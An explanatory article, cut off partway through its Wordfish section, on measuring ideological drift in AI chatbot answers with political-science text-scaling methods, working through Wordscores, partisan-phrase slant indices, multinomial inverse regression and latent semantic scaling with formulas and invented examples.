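# Measuring ideological drift in AI model outputs with political science text-scaling methods

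## What ideological drift is, and why it is hard to read from words

Ideological drift in a large language model is a change in the political character of its answers to the same questions over time, between versions or under different settings. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, are computer systems that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Their political output has become a public matter because people consult them about politics. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) cite a March 2026 poll in which 39 percent of Americans said they had used AI to understand politics, even if only rarely.

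Political scientists use text scaling to estimate a numerical position, usually between left and right, for a text or its author from the words in the text. In principle, a researcher could measure drift by running a chatbot's answers from last year and this year through the same procedure and subtracting one number from the other. But anything that changes the words affects the estimates, and an update to a chatbot may change the positions it takes, the subjects it dwells on, its writing style and its readiness to answer, all at once.

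### Where the changes come from

The most visible source of change is a new release, when a company publishes a model under a new name or number on a known date. The released model may not be wholly new. Timoneda (2026) points out in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* that a developer can repeat only the later stages of training, with new rules and new examples of preferred answers, which costs less than training from scratch.

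Companies also update models without changing their names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that the provider can reassign to newer versions. The balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Some of these changes have a known cause. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) asked twelve models more than 12,000 questions almost daily. GPT-4o's answers changed abruptly in early October 2024, when it switched from its May version to its August one. Several Claude and GPT models also changed abruptly on September 3, and nobody outside the companies knows why.

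A system prompt contains instructions that a company places before every conversation with its model. The company can edit it in minutes without retraining the model. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 xAI used the system prompt to tell its chatbot Grok to assume that some media information is biased, and that users complained that Grok had turned to the right.

The fourth source is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples or of comparisons between better and worse answers. Fine-tuning can change political answers substantially, and its effect depends on the training method as well as the examples. In *Value Drifts* (2025), training towards opposition on abortion raised the share of opposing answers by 68 percentage points with one method and by 7 with another.

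These sources overlap, since a release or a silent update often contains fine-tuning. Filters that block or rewrite answers, and web searches that bring in new material, make the sources harder to separate. Timoneda notes that developers disclose only part of this, so an outsider, who has only two sets of answers to compare, usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

### What can differ between two answers

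Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot whether the country should admit more immigrants, then asks again after an update. Each invented pair of answers below is meant to change one feature while keeping the others as constant as a short example allows.

| Feature | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stance | The country should admit more immigrants, not fewer. | The country should admit fewer immigrants, not more. |
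| Topic mix | Yes. Hospitals and farms are short of workers. | Yes. More visas would improve border security, because fewer people would cross illegally. |
| Style | Yes. Hospitals and farms are short of workers. | On balance, probably yes. The evidence suggests that hospitals and farms may be short of workers. |
| Engagement | Yes. Hospitals and farms are short of workers. | People disagree. Some point to hospitals and farms that are short of workers, others to the cost of housing. |

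Stance is the position a text takes on a stated issue: for, against, mixed or none. Most people mean stance when they ask whether a chatbot has moved left or right.

Topic mix is the share of a body of text that goes to each subject. Both answers in the second pair favour more immigration, but the later one mentions "border security", a phrase that Republicans in the US Congress used much more often than Democrats in 2005, according to *What Drives Media Slant* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2010). A method that counts such phrases would tend to place the later answer further right. The mix of questions also affects the result. When The New York Times tested Grok in July 2025, xAI's updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData (2025). A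 test with enough extra questions on abortion and discrimination could have shown the same chatbot drifting left.

Style covers features of wording and form that carry no position, such as length, hedging, formality and the use of lists. Cen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When asked to predict vote shares by gender, the model initially opened its refusal with "It's not possible to accurately predict". After September 3, it typically apologized before declining on much the same grounds. Such small changes persisted across questions and produced a measurable jump in the numerical representation of the answers.

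Engagement is whether the model takes a position at all, rather than refusing or only describing several views. It makes averages hard to interpret. Timoneda observes that auditors typically give a refusal the midpoint of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, a chatbot that refuses everyone therefore gets a mean of 5. A chatbot that gives everybody a balanced answer also gets a 5, and one that gives liberal answers to liberals and conservative answers to conservatives could get the same score.

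Real updates shift these features in different combinations. Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations twice a day for 30 days to score 40 presidential actions from −5 to +5 and add a short comment. After Mistral's chat interface changed in late September, its comments on the actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, and its scores became milder. On several days, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores and used words expressing doubt roughly twice as often, but its comments stayed the usual length. For a period, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote longer comments while its scores for the actions hardly changed. Comment length would therefore have been a poor guide to whether the judgments had changed.

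### From text to a table of counts

A researcher has to turn text into numbers before any scaling method can produce a position. *Text as Data* (Gentzkow, Kelly and Taddy, 2019) describes three steps: represent the raw text as a numerical table, use the table to predict something unknown about each document, and use the prediction. Here the unknown is a political position, and the researcher uses the predictions to compare versions of a model.

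The table has one row for each document and one column for each word, and each cell shows how often the word occurs in that document. Researchers usually shrink the table first by dropping very common words such as "the" and very rare ones, and by cutting related words down to a shared stem, so that "economics" and "economically" fall into one column. Each of these choices can affect the results, since a word that one researcher discards may be what another wants to study. The researcher must also decide what counts as a document. For a legislator it could be a single day's speech or a whole career of speeches, and for a chatbot it could be one answer or everything a version wrote in reply to a set of questions.

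A table of single-word counts rests on the bag-of-words assumption: word order does not matter. The two opposed answers in the stance pair above show what that can cost. They contain the same eight words once each, so their rows are identical. Counting two-word phrases, or bigrams, restores a little of the order:

| Answer | more | fewer | immigrants | admit more | more immigrants | admit fewer | fewer immigrants |
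|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For more immigration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| For less immigration | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With bigrams, the rows differ, though the two answers still share four of their seven bigrams. The two answers in the style pair agree with each other but differ far more in wording, since the later version adds nine words and loses one. Single-word counts therefore show a large change when the style changes and none when the position reverses.

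That is an extreme case. The assumption matters less over thousands of words, because supporters and opponents of a policy tend to choose different vocabulary, and bigrams preserve some of the word order. "Death tax" is a strongly partisan phrase in American politics, while "death" and "tax" are weak evidence of partisanship on their own. Longer phrases would preserve more of the order, but the number of possible columns grows exponentially with phrase length, so most researchers stop at two or three words.

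A little algebra shows why the counts alone cannot settle the cause of a change. Take the simplest kind of score, a weighted sum of word frequencies:

score = Σ w(j) · f(j)

Here f(j) is the share of all the words that are word j, and w(j) is the weight that the method gives to that word, positive for the right and negative for the left. With the weights fixed, the difference between two versions is the sum of w(j) times the change in f(j). Each frequency in turn depends on the topics:

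f(j) = Σ s(k) · f(j, k)

where s(k) is topic k's share of the text and f(j, k) is the frequency of word j within that topic. The score can move because the shares s(k) have moved, even if the model writes exactly as before on every topic. Holding the shares constant removes this possibility, but the frequencies within each topic still mix stance with style and engagement.

The difference between topic and wording matters for human speech too. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) measured the partisanship of speech in Congress from 1873 to 2016. They attributed its recent rise more to the parties discussing the same topics in different words than to their choosing different topics.

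### Ideal points, and who has them

Scaling methods try to estimate an ideal point, which is a position on a latent scale, one that researchers can't observe directly and infer from behaviour, traditionally voting. If some senators regularly vote together and against others, a statistical model can place them along a line so that their positions account for the pattern. *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020) estimated positions from senators' speeches instead, and obtained results close to those from votes. Some text methods fix the scale in advance using texts or speakers whose positions are known, while others derive it from the main way the texts differ.

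Even for politicians, an estimate of ideology depends partly on the data used to make it. *Estimating Consensus Ideal Points Using Multi-Source Data* (2026) treats each estimate as a combination of a hypothetical true ideal point and features specific to the data source, and warns that votes and campaign platforms can yield very different positions.

Political scientists built text-scaling methods for legislators, parties and newspapers. *Making Political Text Scaling Comparable* (Parschan, 2026) lists party manifestos, parliamentary speeches and political tweets as the usual material. The people who produce these texts largely choose their own subjects and speak for themselves. A senator who repeatedly returns to border security shows that it is a priority, so the choice of subject can reasonably count towards the senator's position. With a chatbot, the user picks the subject, and a partisan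 phrase in the answer may come from someone else's argument that the user asked it to summarise. Researchers can also check an estimate from a senator's speeches against the senator's voting record, but a chatbot has no such record.

A chatbot may not even have a single ideal point. Timoneda argues that its political behaviour is a policy that varies with the user, the topic and the release, rather than a fixed ideological position. If so, a single score is an average over whichever users and questions the researcher included. That average can still be useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot if the researcher keeps the users and questions the same for both.

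### What a valid measure would have to do

A measure is valid to the extent that it captures what its users think it captures. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence that it does. Content validity means that the measure covers the whole concept and nothing else. Questions about immigration alone, for example, would be a thin basis for a general left–right score. Convergent validity means that the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Gentzkow and Shapiro compared their index of newspaper language with ratings from readers of a media website and found a modest correlation of 0.40. They did not expect a perfect match, since most papers had only a few ratings and readers were judging the opinion pages as well as the news.

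Discriminant validity is evidence that a measure does not respond to things it is not meant to measure. The same newspaper data include a case where it was lacking. The Chicago Defender, a historically Black newspaper, scored more than 13 standard deviations from the average, largely because of the phrase "African American", which strongly predicts liberal ideology in Congress. In a newspaper that covers Black life in Chicago, the phrase may reflect little more than the subject. Gentzkow and Shapiro left the newspaper out. Predictive validity is a measure's ability to forecast something outside the data that produced the score, such as a legislator's later votes or a chatbot's stance on new questions.

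Discriminant validity, meaning that a score reflects ideology and not other features of the text, is the hardest requirement for measuring drift. A method that correctly ranks parties from left to right may still be useless for comparing two versions of a chatbot. Socialist and conservative manifestos differ hugely, but the ideological difference between versions may be small enough for a change in hedging to swamp it. *Changing Tunes*, a study of 36 weeks of chatbot answers, found both a small shift to the right and more hedging. Detecting a change is easier than establishing that it is ideological. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reports that a statistical test reliably detected changes of system prompt from a model's output, but it leaves separating ideological shifts from irrelevant variation to future work.

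### Slant is a separate target from stance

One could reply that the question is too strict, because wording can matter even when the position behind it does not change. Slant is a text's closeness to the language or views of one political side, whether or not the text takes a position. A chatbot could argue in one version that "undocumented immigrants" with jobs should be allowed to stay, and in the next that "illegal aliens" with jobs should be allowed to stay. Its stance would be the same, but its slant would have moved towards the Republicans, who favoured "illegal aliens" in the congressional data. Gentzkow and Shapiro state that their index compares newspapers with one another, not with a benchmark of unbiased reporting.

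There is good evidence that such wording affects readers. In April 2013 the Associated Press, a news agency whose copy many American outlets reprint, banned the term "illegal immigrant". Djourelova (2023), in *Persuasion through Slanted Language*, compared places where local media relied on the agency to different degrees, before and after the ban. Greater exposure to the ban was associated with lower support for restrictive immigration policies and had no effect on views about other issues. The effect was small. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), one standard deviation more reliance on the agency's copy was associated with a 0.8 percentage point drop in support for more border security, about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats.

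The case also shows that a general slant score can stay flat through a change of wording that influences readers. The banned label nearly disappeared from the agency's immigration coverage, but an index of how closely that coverage resembled Republican or Democratic speech did not change with the ban. A slant score can also jump merely because a chatbot changes the subject. Researchers therefore need evidence about a chatbot's partisan language to claim that its slant has drifted, and evidence about the positions it takes to claim that its stance has.

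## Scales fixed by reference texts, partisan phrases or seed words

An anchored method is a scaling method whose scale the researcher fixes in advance, using reference texts, labelled speakers or seed words. Most anchored methods use the weighted sum of word frequencies described earlier, Σ w(j) · f(j), and differ mainly in where the weights come from. They appeal to researchers measuring drift because the same weights can apply to every version of a chatbot. A change in score then means that the word frequencies have changed, but not necessarily the stance, as a small invented example shows.

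### Wordscores step by step

Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003) introduced Wordscores in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*. Political scientists adopted it quickly. In *Validating Wordscores*, Bruinsma and Gemenis (2017) counted 146 empirical applications, to texts ranging from party manifestos to Supreme Court briefs and reports from state lotteries.

The researcher starts with reference texts and treats their positions as known. One of the original applications used the 1992 manifestos of the British Labour, Liberal Democrat and Conservative parties to place the same parties' 1997 manifestos. The 1992 positions came from a survey of experts.

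Suppose instead there are two reference texts, one on the left at −1 and one on the right at +1, and a vocabulary of only three words. Two versions of a chatbot, A and B, have each written some answers. The two versions take the same stance on every issue, but users asked B more about immigration.

| Uses per 100 words | "inequality" | "border" | "policy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left reference (−1) | 40 | 10 | 50 |
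| Right reference (+1) | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Version A | 10 | 10 | 80 |
| Version B | 5 | 15 | 80 |

Wordscores first turns the counts in the reference texts into relative frequencies, so that a long reference text carries no more weight than a short one. It then asks how likely it is that a given word came from each reference text:

P(r | w) = F(w, r) / Σ F(w, r)

F(w, r) is the frequency of word w in reference text r, and the sum runs over all the reference texts. For "inequality", the probability of the left reference is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8, and the probability of the right reference is 0.2.

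The score of a word is the average position of the reference texts, weighted by these probabilities:

S(w) = Σ P(r | w) · A(r)

where A(r) is the position that the researcher assigned to text r. "Inequality" gets 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6. By the same arithmetic "border" gets +0.6, and "policy", which both sides use equally, gets 0. No human has to decide that "border" is a right-wing word, and the procedure would work the same way in a language that the researcher cannot read.

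A new text then receives the average score of its words, weighted by how often it uses each one. Version A scores 0.10 × (−0.6) + 0.10 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0 = 0. Version B scores 0.05 × (−0.6) + 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.80 × 0 = 0.06. Version B therefore scores further to the right, although only the subject of the questions changed.

A significance test would not explain the gap of 0.06 between the versions. Laver and colleagues gave Wordscores a standard error, which earlier methods of coding manifestos had lacked. It is the standard deviation of the word scores around the text's score, divided by the square root of the number of scored words. With 100 words from each version, the gap is about 1.6 standard errors, small enough to be chance, and with 10,000 words from each it is about 16. A larger sample makes the researcher surer that the word frequencies differ but doesn't show why they differ.

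The formula also treats every word as an independent draw, so it understates the uncertainty. Perry and Benoit (2022), in *A Better Wordscores*, re-estimated the uncertainty for a closely related method by resampling whole sentences, including those in the reference texts. The median standard error grew by a factor of 1.3.

### Two ways of stretching the scores

Raw scores bunch together near the middle. If the researcher scores the reference texts with the word scores they produced, the left one gets −0.18 and the right one +0.18, far from their assigned scores of −1 and +1, because half of their words are "policy". Real texts share most of their words, so the bunching is usually severe, and researchers stretch the scores to make them readable.

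The original rescaling stretches the new texts until they are as spread out as the reference texts:

rescaled = mean + (raw − mean) × SD(references) / SD(new texts)

The mean is the average of the new texts' raw scores, and SD is the standard deviation. In the example, the mean is 0.03, and the standard deviation is 1.41 for the reference positions and 0.042 for the two versions' raw scores. The formula therefore multiplies each version's distance from the mean by about 33. Version A's score becomes −0.97 and version B's becomes 1.03, which puts them as far apart as the left and right references.

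With two new texts and references at −1 and +1, the formula widens any raw gap, however small, to exactly two units. Two samples from the same unchanged model would also end up two units apart unless their raw scores were identical, so the procedure would almost always fail a null test.

The result also depends on which other texts the researcher scores at the same time. If the researcher adds a version C that writes 15, 5 and 80, its raw score is −0.06. The mean of the three raw scores is now 0 and their standard deviation 0.06, so the multiplier falls to about 24. Version A moves from −0.97 to 0 and version B from 1.03 to 1.41, although their texts are unchanged.

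Using the formula means assuming that the new texts are as spread out as the references. That is a reasonable guess for three parties at successive elections but a poor one for two versions of one chatbot. Laver and colleagues described the rescaling as a research design choice, separate from the method, and recommended always reporting the raw scores too.

Lanny Martin and Georg Vanberg proposed an alternative that uses the raw scores of two reference texts as fixed points:

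rescaled = A(L) + (raw − raw(L)) × (A(R) − A(L)) / (raw(R) − raw(L))

L and R are the left and right references. Version A now gets −1 + 0.18 × 2 / 0.36 = 0, and version B gets −1 + 0.24 × 2 / 0.36 = 0.33. Adding version C changes neither number. This is the better choice for comparing versions of a chatbot, but the score still moves a third of the way from the centre to the right reference when no stance has changed.

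The two rescalings can differ on the direction of a party's movement as well as its size. In *Reply to Benoit and Laver*, Martin and Vanberg return to the British manifestos, where the Liberal Democrats' raw score rose from 9.98 in 1992 to 10.22 in 1997, a small move away from Labour's 1992 score of 9.51 and towards the Conservatives' 11.28. The original rescaling shows a move to the left because it compares the stretched 1997 score with the experts' 1992 placement of the party and ignores the raw score of the 1992 text. Expert surveys also had the party moving left, so the original rescaling may have reached the right answer, but Martin and Vanberg object that it did so by adding an assumption that the words do not support.

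Benoit and Laver defended the original in *Compared to what?* and objected, among other things, that the alternative's results depend heavily on the reference texts. Suppose someone adds 100 uses of "policy" to every 100 words of each reference. The word scores stay the same, but the references' own raw scores shrink to −0.09 and +0.09, and version B's rescaled score doubles from 0.33 to 0.67. Martin and Vanberg reply that this is correct behaviour, since the new text is more extreme relative to the padded references. Either way, the score has meaning only relative to the particular references, so a drift of 0.33 on one set cannot be compared with a drift of 0.33 on another.

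With three or more reference texts, only two can serve as fixed points, so the others will generally not keep the positions the researcher assigned to them.

### What Wordscores assumes about language

Wordscores originally had no statistical model, so it was unclear what had to be true of political language for the scores to be right. In *Understanding Wordscores*, Lowe (2008) identified an implicit model. He showed that the procedure approximates correspondence analysis, which places the rows and columns of a table of counts on a common scale. Correspondence analysis in turn approximates an ideal point model in which words and authors both have positions, and authors use a word most when its position is close to their own.

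These approximations hold only under certain conditions, and Bruinsma and Gemenis list six such conditions from Lowe's analysis. Two require all words to be equally informative and equally likely to appear. Neither is ever true, because every kind of text contains a few very common words, many rare ones, and many that carry no political information. Two others contradict each other, because one requires the words to spread out past the texts in both directions and the other requires the texts to spread out past the words. Meeting both would take an infinite amount of data. Lowe concluded that some bias is unavoidable.

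The most visible bias is the pull of scores towards the centre. The original rescaling corrects their spread but not their mean. If every text has moved to the right, the raw mean will have moved too little, and the rescaling leaves that error in place. Someone tracking several companies' chatbots after a political upheaval would want to detect this kind of joint movement.

Removing very common and very rare words reduces the problem. Perry and Benoit's class affinity model treats a speaker as switching between choosing words like the left reference text and choosing words like the right one, and it estimates the share of time spent on each. They prove that Wordscores with the Martin–Vanberg rescaling gives approximately the same answer as this model for texts roughly balanced between the two references, so the procedure is less arbitrary than it looked in 2008.

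A sounder model does not solve the problem of topic, however. Perry and Benoit applied theirs to a 1991 debate in the Irish parliament on a motion of confidence in the government. They used the prime minister's speech as the government reference and the speeches of two opposition party leaders as the opposition reference. Every member voted with their party, so their stances on the motion are known. Two of the opposition members who scored closest to the government side, Garret FitzGerald and Peter Barry, had attacked the government over its poor economic performance instead of its corruption scandals. Words such as "economic" and "development" count towards the government on this scale. Their speeches are real counterparts of version B, because they took the same stance as other opposition speeches but scored closer to the government when the subject was different.

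### Partisan phrases in newspapers

Few newspapers publish manifestos, so Gentzkow and Shapiro anchored their slant index to the 2005 US Congressional Record, which contains thousands of speeches by people with known parties and constituencies.

They began by finding partisan phrases, which one party's legislators use much more than the other's. Their favourite example is the tax on inherited wealth. Republicans said "death tax" 365 times that year and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. Republican leaders had trained their members to say "death tax".

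To rank phrases, Gentzkow and Shapiro used Pearson's chi-squared statistic, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both parties used the phrase at the same rate. If the two parties speak about equally much in total and the phrase is rare, the statistic comes to roughly

χ² ≈ (r − d)² / (r + d)

where r and d are the Republican and Democratic counts. On that simplification "death tax" scores about 272 and "estate tax" about 92. A phrase with nine Republican uses and one Democratic use is almost as lopsided as "death tax" but scores only 6.4, since ten uses are weak evidence. According to Taddy (2010), in *Multinomial Inverse Regression for Text Analysis*, the study kept the 1,000 two- and three-word phrases with the highest values.

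The statistic picks out any phrase that separates the parties, including phrases that merely name a subject. Taddy lists some of the most lopsided phrases that both parties used, including "Earth Day" and "clean drinking water" on the Democratic side and "temporary worker program" and the name of the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri on the Republican side.

The next step gives each phrase a weight. Gentzkow and Shapiro measured a legislator's ideology by George W. Bush's share of the two-party vote in the legislator's state or district in 2004, which correlates highly with measures built from votes in Congress. For each phrase p they fitted a straight line across legislators:

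f(p, c) = a(p) + b(p) · y(c) + error

Here f(p, c) is the phrase's share of all the selected phrases that legislator c used, and y(c) is the legislator's ideology. The slope b(p) shows how much more common the phrase becomes as ideology moves to the right. The slant of newspaper n is then

slant(n) = Σ b(p) · [f(p, n) − a(p)] / Σ b(p)²

A newspaper's index is the ideology a legislator would need for the fitted lines to match the newspaper's phrase use as closely as possible. The index thus has a concrete unit, a vote share, which Wordscores lacks. Gentzkow and Shapiro computed it for 433 daily newspapers, excluding Associated Press stories and, where they could, opinion pieces.

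This formula can be applied to the earlier example by treating the two reference texts as legislators at −1 and +1 and the single words as phrases. "Policy" drops out because both sides use it equally. "Border" makes up half of the remaining words in version A and three quarters in version B. The fitted line for "border" has an intercept of 0.5 and a slope of 0.3, and the line for "inequality" has the same intercept and a slope of −0.3. Version A's slant is therefore 0, and version B's is 0.15 / 0.18, or 0.83.

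The same change of topic now measures more than double the 0.33 obtained with Wordscores and the Martin–Vanberg rescaling. The increase comes from dropping the word "policy", not from the new formula. The slant formula also gives 0.33 if "policy" is kept, and Wordscores gives 0.83 if it is dropped.

Counting neutral words means that a wordier style moves scores towards the centre. If version B added 100 uses of "policy" to every 100 words, its score would fall from 0.33 to 0.17, and an observer might report that the chatbot had become more moderate. Excluding neutral words prevents this, but the score then depends entirely on the balance among a small number of partisan phrases, which is what topic mix distorts most.

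### Multinomial inverse regression

Gentzkow and Shapiro's index handles each phrase separately. The obvious alternative would be a single regression that predicts ideology from all the phrases at once, but there are 1,000 phrases and only 529 members of Congress in the data, far too few to pin down 1,000 weights. Taddy set out to build a statistical model that would do the job of the slant index, and his solution was to turn the regression around. Instead of predicting ideology from words, multinomial inverse regression predicts words from ideology:

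q(j, y) = exp[α(j) + y · φ(j)] / Σ exp[α(l) + y · φ(l)]

The left side is the probability that a phrase chosen by a speaker with ideology y is phrase j, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The term α(j) measures how common the phrase is overall, and φ(j) measures how strongly it leans to one side. A penalty on large values of φ sets many of them to exactly zero, so phrases without a reliable lean are left out of the score.

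A text's score is again a weighted sum, z = Σ φ(j) · f(j). Taddy shows that, if the model is right, z keeps all the information about ideology in the word counts. The researcher can therefore drop the thousands of counts and convert z into the original units with an ordinary regression of ideology on z.

In the three-word example, without the penalty, φ is −0.69 for "inequality", +0.69 for "border" and 0 for "policy". Version A gets z = 0, version B gets 0.069, and the references get −0.208 and +0.208. Dividing by 0.208 puts version B at 0.33 again. The methods agree this closely only because the example is symmetrical, but their agreement illustrates that a more advanced estimator will not by itself separate topic from stance.

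In the model's general form, word probabilities can depend on several variables, so a researcher who knows each speech's subject could include it alongside ideology. The φ for ideology would then reflect differences in how the two sides talk about the same subject. This requires topic labels for the reference speeches, and both versions of the chatbot would still need to answer the same mix of questions.

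Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2020), in *Media Slant is Contagious*, fitted a model of this type to about 183,000 congressional speeches from 2005 to 2008, using party as the measure of ideology, and applied it to 15.1 million snippets of local newspaper articles. In their main results, they measured a newspaper's slant as the percentage of its articles that lean Republican. Applied to a chatbot's answers, this measure would count an answer just right of the midpoint the same as one far to the right. If many answers were close to the midpoint, a trivial change in wording could move a large share of them across it.

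A related mistake is to treat a classifier's output as a political position. A classifier that labels texts left-wing or right-wing measures how strong the evidence for a label is, and longer texts contain more evidence. Perry and Benoit trained a standard classifier on the party leaders' speeches in the Irish debate and found that it was implausibly certain about nearly every other speaker, and that longer speeches tended to look more extreme. A chatbot would therefore appear to become more extreme if its answers grew longer.

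### Seed words and latent semantic scaling

Latent semantic scaling, which Kohei Watanabe proposed in 2020, starts from a short list of seed words that the researcher scores, for instance −1 for "equality" and +1 for "deregulation". The method extends those scores to the rest of the vocabulary and needs neither reference texts nor labelled speakers.

It does so by measuring which words appear in similar sentences. The software first splits a large collection of texts into sentences, which is necessary for accurate estimates according to quanteda's *Latent Semantic Scaling*, a tutorial for a text-analysis package. It then counts which words occur in which sentences and compresses the resulting table, turning each word into a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers, called a vector. Words from similar sentences get similar vectors.

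A word's score is its average similarity to the seeds, with each similarity multiplied by the seed's own score. If "border" has a similarity of 0.1 to "equality" (scored −1) and 0.5 to "deregulation" (scored +1), its score is (−1 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.2. A document's score is the average of its words' scores, weighted by frequency, as in Wordscores.

The method takes little effort and covers words that the researcher never thought of, but words used in similar contexts do not always signal political agreement. People who attack deregulation use the word about as often as people who defend it, and with much the same vocabulary of firms, rules and markets. An answer that opposes deregulation at length could therefore get a right-leaning score.

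According to the documentation for LSX's *textmodel_lss*, which implements latent semantic scaling, seeds at both ends of the scale usually work better than seeds at one end, and a seed's final score tends to diverge from the one the user gave it because the other seeds affect it too. R-universe's *LSX 1.4.2* lists a ready-made set of seeds for left–right ideology, which saves work but builds someone else's idea of left and right into the measure. Daichi Mochihashi, who has developed a probabilistic version of the method, calls the original's estimates "usually very noisy" in *Probabilistic Latent Semantic Scaling*.

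Two settings are especially risky for measuring drift. The first converts document scores to z-scores, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the documents scored. If there are only two documents, they score about −0.71 and +0.71 however little they differ, a fault shared with the original Wordscores rescaling. The second is the choice of texts used to train the vectors. If the researcher trains them separately on each version's answers, the same word can have a different score in each, and the scale is no longer fixed. Using one separate collection for every version avoids this.

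### How the anchors shape the answer

Once the weights are fixed, an error that affects both versions equally disappears when the researcher subtracts one score from the other, which is an advantage of measuring change instead of level. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) applies partisan phrases to chatbots and suggests that Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday language than Republican ones. If so, ordinary text from both versions would score left of zero, but the difference between their scores could still be informative. Subtraction does not remove errors that grow or shrink as the text changes, and the choice of anchors can produce such errors in at least four ways.

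Some of a chatbot's words may not appear in the references. Bruinsma and Gemenis noticed that the original article and the software treat these words differently. The article divides each word's count by the total number of words in the new text, so a word missing from the references adds nothing to the score but still counts towards the length. The software divides only by the number of words that also appear in the references.

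The article's version moves a text's score towards 0 as its share of unknown words rises. This is a move towards the centre when the references are at −1 and +1, but a shift to one side on a scale that does not have 0 in the middle. Labour's 1997 manifesto, for example, had a raw score of 10.40. If a fifth of its words had been unknown, the article's rule would have lowered the score to about 8.3, further left than any manifesto in the comparison.

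The software's rule avoids that distortion but leaves out new vocabulary. A chatbot could adopt a loaded term that no reference text contains, and the term would not count toward its score. Laver and colleagues recommend long reference texts for this reason, and their British manifestos ran to between 10,000 and 30,000 words each. Widmer and colleagues restrict the vocabulary explicitly, keeping only the 14,224 two-word phrases that occur in both Congress and the newspapers. Anyone comparing chatbot versions should at least report what share of each version's words the scale covers, because a change in that share alone can move the score.

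Vocabulary also goes out of date. Gentzkow and Shapiro found that "personal account" was strongly Republican in 2005 and "private account" strongly Democratic, because the two parties used different names for a proposal to let workers invest part of their Social Security contributions. That debate ended two decades ago, and a chatbot that writes "personal account" today is probably explaining how to log in to a website. A scale based on the 2005 phrases would still count the phrase as Republican.

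The natural response is to update the references, but this creates a new problem if each version gets the weights of its own year. The difference between two scores then has two parts:

new score − old score = Σ w_old(j) · [f_new(j) − f_old(j)] + Σ [w_new(j) − w_old(j)] · f_new(j)

The first part is the change in the chatbot's words, measured on the old scale, and the second is the change in the scale. Suppose both parties took up the word "border" until its weight fell from 0.6 to 0, while the other weights stayed the same. Version A's score would fall from 0 to −0.06 even if its answers did not change. A chatbot can therefore appear to drift because politicians talk differently. Scoring both versions with the old weights, and then both with the new ones, separates the two parts.

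A mismatch in genre causes problems even when the reference texts use current vocabulary. Laver and colleagues found that manifestos and parliamentary speeches use very different words, and they advise against using one to score the other. Politicians don't write like chatbots, which use headings, lists and offers of further help, so any set of political reference texts goes against this advice to some degree.

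The harm comes mostly from common words. Suppose that "the" makes up 6 percent of the left reference and 5 percent of the right one, for reasons of style. Its word score is only −0.09, but in a text where 6 percent of the words are "the", it adds −0.0055 to the text's score. A strongly partisan phrase with a score of 0.9, used once in 10,000 words, adds 0.00009, about sixty times less. Perry and Benoit found that "and" and "the" had a large influence on their estimates for the Irish debate, so they removed such words. Widmer and colleagues likewise removed phrases that belong to congressional procedure. Neither step deals with the words of hedging and politeness that may change between versions of a chatbot, such as "however", "perspective" and "important", many of which are missing from standard lists of common words.

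Finally, someone has to decide who counts as left and who as right. Laver and colleagues relied on experts, Gentzkow and Shapiro on the 2004 presidential vote, and Widmer and colleagues on party membership. These choices usually put the same people on each side, but they define different scales. A Democrat from a district that voted for Bush is on the left by party and towards the right by vote share. All three are also tied to a country and a period. A chatbot that endorsed public health insurance in words familiar from British politics would be hard to place on a scale built from American legislators' speeches.

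The references must also span the range of interest. If both come from moderates, they will share most of their vocabulary, and the scale will depend on the few remaining differences, whether or not these are ideological. If they come from the extremes, most chatbots will get similar scores near the middle. The Irish debate had a subtler problem, because its references were speeches for and against a government. The scale therefore measured resemblance to either side of that dispute, and no statistical refinement could have turned it into a left–right scale.

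Researchers have to choose some set of anchors, as Laver and colleagues point out, because any claim that one text is to the left of another needs an external point of reference. They can test how much a result depends on that choice by repeating the comparison with a different year of Congress, a different pair of parties or a different list of seed words. This is practical because computing new word scores takes little effort once the texts are in digital form. If the drift is rightward under one set of anchors and leftward under an equally defensible set, it is poor evidence of any change in stance.

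## Scales found without reference texts

An unanchored scaling method finds the main dimension along which a set of texts differ, without using reference texts, labelled speakers or seed words. The researcher does not have to choose anchors, but has to interpret the dimension afterwards. For successive versions of a chatbot, the dimension could run from left-wing to right-wing answers, or from short, blunt answers to long, hedged ones.

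### How Wordfish works

Wordfish is the best-known unanchored method. Slapin and Proksch (2008) designed it to track parties' positions from one election to the next, and described it in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*.

Wordfish treats the number of times that word j appears in document i as a draw from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts in which the variance equals the mean. The expected count, λ(i, j), depends on four quantities:

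log λ(i, j) = α(i) + ψ(j) + β(j) · θ(i)

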